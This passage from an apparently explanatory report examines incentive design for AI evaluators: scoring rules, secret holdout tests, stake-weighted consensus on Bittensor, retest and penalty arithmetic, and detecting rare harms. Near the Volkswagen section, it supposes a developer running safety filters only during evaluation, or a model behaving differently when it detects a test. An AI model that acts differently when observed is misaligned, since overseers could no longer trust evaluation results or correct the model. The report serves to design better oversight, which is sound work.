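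Punishing IVOs only for missed dangers also encourages false alarms. An IVO could protect its licence by listing every conceivable fault, which would bury the serious ones and delay harmless products. The model leaves this problem out because its regulators never accuse a safe company. A developer that chooses its verifier will avoid an IVO that raises false alarms, but it will also avoid one whose criticism is justified. Under random assignment, the government would need to penalise false alarms itself, and repeat evaluations could help to identify them.

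## Setting the score and checking for neglect

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator has to turn its results into a score or set a pass mark, and developers will respond to whichever rule it uses.

### A weighted score or a minimum standard

Suppose model A scores 95 on capability and 40 on safety, while model B scores 80 and 75. If capability counts for 80 percent of the total and safety for 20 percent, A wins 84 to 79. If the buyer instead takes the most capable model with a safety score of at least 60, B wins because A falls below that minimum.

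The buyer could also use the harmonic mean, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply. A would then get 56 and B 77. The table shows how much one extra point on each test adds to the final score.

| Rule | A: capability | A: safety | B: capability | B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted 80/20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety floor of 60, then capability | 0 | 0, until the 20th point makes A eligible | 1 | 0 |
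| Harmonic mean | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Under the weighted score, A's developer would gain from a change that raised capability by one point and lowered safety by three. Giving safety more weight makes that trade less attractive, but A stays ahead until safety makes up 30 percent of the score.

The floor gives A's developer a strong reason to raise safety by 20 points but no reason to raise it by only 10. B's developer can let safety slip from 75 to 60 without penalty, and probably will if safety work competes with capability work for chips. Combining the two rules helps with this, because B must then pass the floor and compete on the weighted score, where losing those 15 points would lower its total by 3.

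A floor also means that a lucky result can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose chance typically moves a safety score by 5 points. A model whose true score is 55 would pass a floor of 60 about 16 percent of the time. If its developer can take the test five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 58 percent, so the evaluator should limit attempts or count them all. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the authority publish the acceptable failure rate and the range of uses before any testing starts. Those choices determine how many tests are needed, and publishing them first prevents anyone from moving the floor after seeing who failed.

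The harmonic mean avoids a sharp cutoff but can give a few bad results too much influence. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that tests how well models make software run faster, uses a harmonic mean. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the ten worst tasks carried between 59 and 83 percent of the weight in a model's score. Limiting how much any single task could lower the score changed six of the eight ranks.

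The multitask model can also help to set the weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the benchmark designer as the principal and the AI developer as the agent. With a single test, the best weight is

v = x × w / (x + r × s)

where *w* is the value to society of a better result, *x* is how cheaply the developer can improve it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. Let *r* be 1. A coding test with a value of 1, an *x* of 4 and noise of 1 gets a weight of 0.8. A safety test with a value of 3, an *x* of 1 and noise of 5 gets only 0.5, although it matters three times as much. Cutting its noise to 1 would raise its weight to 1.5.

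This supports spending money on precise safety tests, but the choice of *w* is political. When Haupt and colleagues audited a standard set of test questions, they based *w* on a survey of what 1,500 workers wanted from AI, and they acknowledge that this leaves out harm to outsiders. A regulator would need different values for *w*.

### Secret tests in a simulated market

Evaluators often keep a holdout, meaning questions or scoring weights that developers cannot see. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated how holdouts affect a whole market. The simulation included developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Six developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

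Each developer's model had an ability level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks independently). The 13 benchmarks weighted these six abilities differently, and so did the customers. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score on a benchmark and customer satisfaction, giving most weight to customers whose needs resembled what that benchmark tested.

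In the runs with language models, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks when the evaluator switched from public benchmarks to secret ones. It widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gaps changed because the secret versions weighted the six dimensions differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 50 in knowledge and 80 in reasoning. On a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65 percent and reasoning at 35 percent, its overall score would be 60.5. On a secret version that weights knowledge at 45 percent and reasoning at 55 percent, its score would rise to 66.5, even though the model is the same. When the secret versions kept the public weights, no benchmark's gap moved consistently in either direction.

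The usual reason for a holdout is to stop developers from training on the questions. The simulation treats that problem as part of the same change in weights, so it cannot isolate the benefit of secrecy. It does suggest the easy precaution of checking that the secret and public versions of a test measure the same mix of abilities. The choice of customers also matters. When Dave and colleagues counted only customers who cared mostly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

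Another simulation included an evaluator that earned money from the developers it tested. Developers could pay to submit several versions and keep the best score, as some did on Chatbot Arena, and could buy early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. In two runs with language models, the average gap widened slightly compared with matching runs without these payments. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. The market became less concentrated in these two runs but more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither change is firmly established.

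Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and warn that it does not predict any real market. They set the benchmark weights and the customers' needs themselves, so the count of 10 out of 13 results from those choices. It is still worth checking on a real leaderboard whether a secret test can make scores more misleading.

### Paying scorers to agree

Some projects replace the single evaluator with many independent scorers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a prototype in which contributors write secret tests and reviewers rate each test's quality from −1 to 2. Tests count for more in a model's score if they are rated higher or come from contributors with better reputations. The platform publishes each test after retiring it, so outsiders can look for cheating. In the full design, participants also deposit money,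 which they can lose for malicious tests or for persistently disagreeing with the consensus. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the consensus.

Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency, pays for agreement on a larger scale. It consists of "subnets", each a market for one AI service, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of currency committed to it. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the system finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score to that level. Validators that stay close to the consensus earn more.

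Suppose a validator with 60 percent of the stake gives a good miner a score of 0.2, while two careful validators with the other 40 percent give it 0.6 and 0.7. The system cuts both higher scores to 0.2, and the careful validators can lose income for scoring accurately. The rule stops a minority from inflating a friend's score, but it depends on honest validators holding most of the stake.

That majority can be very small. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 64 subnets up to February 2025, when Bittensor changed some of its rules. In more than half of them, fewer than 1 percent of accounts held most of the stake. Rewards also followed stake much more closely than performance. Miners' rewards typically had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. "Performance" here is a measure of agreement among validators, so even a strong correlation would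 not have shown that accurate work earns more. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI.

Whether paying for agreement rewards accuracy depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a scorer earns $100 for matching the majority. A careful check costs $40 and is always right, while a quick one costs $5 and always returns "safe". The table shows the scorer's average earnings after costs.

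| What the other scorers do | Share of models that are dangerous | Careful check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 50% | $60 | $45 |
| Check carefully | 1% | $60 | $94 |
| Check quickly | 50% | $10 | $95 |
| Check quickly | 1% | $59 | $95 |

A scorer benefits from careful work only when danger is common and the other scorers are careful too. When danger is rare, each scorer does better by guessing "safe", and a scorer who is the only one to report a real danger gets nothing.

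Validators can also save effort by copying. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reports that some validators did no evaluation, copied other validators' scores and earned as much as honest ones or more. Bittensor's remedy, described in its *Commit Reveal*, is to hide scores until copying is no longer possible. Opentensor simulated this on 30 subnets with historical data. Hiding scores for up to about a day pushed a copier's return below the typical validator's on 20 of them, but the copier would not have earned more on any of the 30 by handing its stake to another validator. Hiding scores also doesn't stop scorers from all guessing "safe".

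Peer prediction is a subtler way to pay for agreement. It rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report, so a surprising answer can earn more than a common one. Its main weakness, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out, is that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. In others, everyone submits uninformative reports and earns at least as much. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models, on the principle that honest and informative answers better predict other answers. That may work for ordinary questions, but if only one scorer can find a danger, that scorer's report predicts little about what the others will report.

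A client can reward accuracy more directly by planting cases with known answers. In the example, a quick check saves the scorer $35. If one job in ten is secretly a model that the client knows to be dangerous, a fine of more than $350 for missing it makes the quick check unprofitable. Opentensor suggests the same approach for Bittensor, with penalties that grow as the tests become rarer, but leaves it for future work.

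Attacks are easier to pay for than opinions, because a client can check an attack by rerunning it. Perturb, a Bittensor subnet that opened in August 2026, rewards people for attacking customers' AI models. According to Compare the Cloud's *Perturb puts a standing army of incentivised researchers on AI model attack* (2026), customers receive a robustness score and a map of their model's weaknesses. A successful attack is good evidence of a flaw, but a high robustness score may only mean that the attackers gave up early. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists how to reward benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) as an open research question.

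### Checking a scheme after launch

The first check has to start before the scheme does. The designer should list the unpriced goals that seem most at risk and record an indicator for each, ideally for a year or more before announcing the payments. For an evaluation contract, one indicator is how often evaluators find planted dangers that the contract does not mention. For a compute subsidy, indicators could include the share of GPU-hours that universities use and the number of safety results that developers publish. Some indicators should stay secret, as the quality inspections in the Fujian factories did, so that nobody works towards them.

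A government should compare changes in these indicators after the launch with changes among similar evaluators outside the scheme, because the indicators may have been changing anyway. Suppose evaluators under a new scheme used to find 50 percent of planted dangers and now find 55 percent, while similar evaluators outside it went from 50 to 65 percent. The scheme has probably left its evaluators' detection rate 10 percentage points lower than it would have been. Researchers had no such comparison group for the British payments to family doctors. A government can create one by choosing at random which half of the evaluators joins in the first year. It should keep measuring after that, because neglect can take years to appear, as it did in Britain.

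An unaffected group is harder to find in a compute market. If a subsidy for some developers raises the rent for everyone, developers outside the scheme get fewer chips. They may cut their safety research too, so comparing the two groups would hide the damage. Comparing regions or types of chip with separate prices would reduce this problem, though developers can often move work between them.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

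Indicators can also be false, and repeating the same test may not reveal this. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

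The laboratories measured correctly, and another laboratory following the same procedure would have got the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars in 2013 and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made the roads or the instruments an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, more than six years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States.

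An AI developer could similarly run extra safety filters during an evaluation and remove them afterwards, or a model could behave differently when it detects a test. A retest under real conditions would therefore be unannounced, use an ordinary customer account, and send requests like those of real customers. Standard test questions are a poor substitute for such requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. However, those requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

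*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows why coverage matters as much as precision. If an audit does not reach some share of real use, the worst-case loss from a wrong decision is at least half that share, however precise the audit is elsewhere. The paper also proposes certificates that lapse after a set number of uses, or as soon as monitoring raises an alarm or the developer changes the system. This would stop a developer from testing one version and selling another.

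### How large the penalty must be

Suppose cheating on an evaluation gains a developer $2 million, and the regulator retests one model in ten. The expected penalty is a tenth of the fine, so the fine must be at least $20 million to cancel the gain:

minimum penalty = gain / chance of being caught = $2 million / 0.1 = $20 million

This assumes that a retest always exposes cheating. If it does so only half the time, the fine must be at least $40 million. Repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test would not have exposed the cheating, so those retests would not have deterred the company, however large the fine.

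The judgment-proof problem also limits fines, because a developer can't pay more than it has. If the developer has only $15 million, the regulator would have to retest at least one model in seven.

Retesting the most suspicious cases first saves money. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a client paid an AI provider for text but could not see which model wrote it. The client checked the answer's length, which was free, and paid for a detailed check only if the answer was short. This left the client 14 percent better off than under the best contract that did not adapt in this way. The experiment used data from older models, but the principle applies to evaluators too.

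Suppose 10 of 100 evaluation reports are careless, and a quick screening flags 20 reports, including 6 of the careless ones. Retesting the flagged reports would catch those 6, while retesting 20 at random would catch 2 on average. But evaluators will soon learn what triggers the screening and can then avoid it, just as a provider can pad its text if it knows that long answers escape inspection. The regulator should therefore keep some of its retests random.

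### Rare and delayed harms

A retest that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety if such answers are rare. Kaur calculates that a model that answers 1 prompt in 100 harmfully has only a 0.5 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95 percent, but a service that answered 100 million such prompts a year would give 10,000 harmful answers. To cut the chance of a false pass to 5 percent at that rate, an evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts, and more if many of them were variations on the same idea.

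Deterrence is also weaker when retests often miss the fault. If a retest happens one time in ten and always finds the fault, the minimum penalty needed to deter a $2 million gain is $20 million. If the retest has only a 5 percent chance of finding the fault, the minimum rises to $400 million, which few evaluators could pay.

Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. To know whether a real campaign is that good, the evaluator has to test it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A client could require that figure in the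 contract.

Delay weakens penalties even when discovery is certain. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a $20 million fine paid ten years later is worth about $7.7 million today, so the regulator would need to charge about $52 million to match an immediate $20 million fine. By then the evaluator may have closed and the staff responsible may have left. The regulator could still collect the fine if it held a deposit for those years, but small evaluators may not be able to afford one.

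When harms are delayed, a designer also has to rely on early indicators, such as near misses or the share of planted dangers that evaluators find. Kaur compares this with medicine, where an early sign such as a blood test can stand in for a later outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Testing whether an AI indicator predicts harm requires keeping the original evaluation records and comparing them with incidents years later. If the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no incidents to compare, so experts have to judge which indicator to use.
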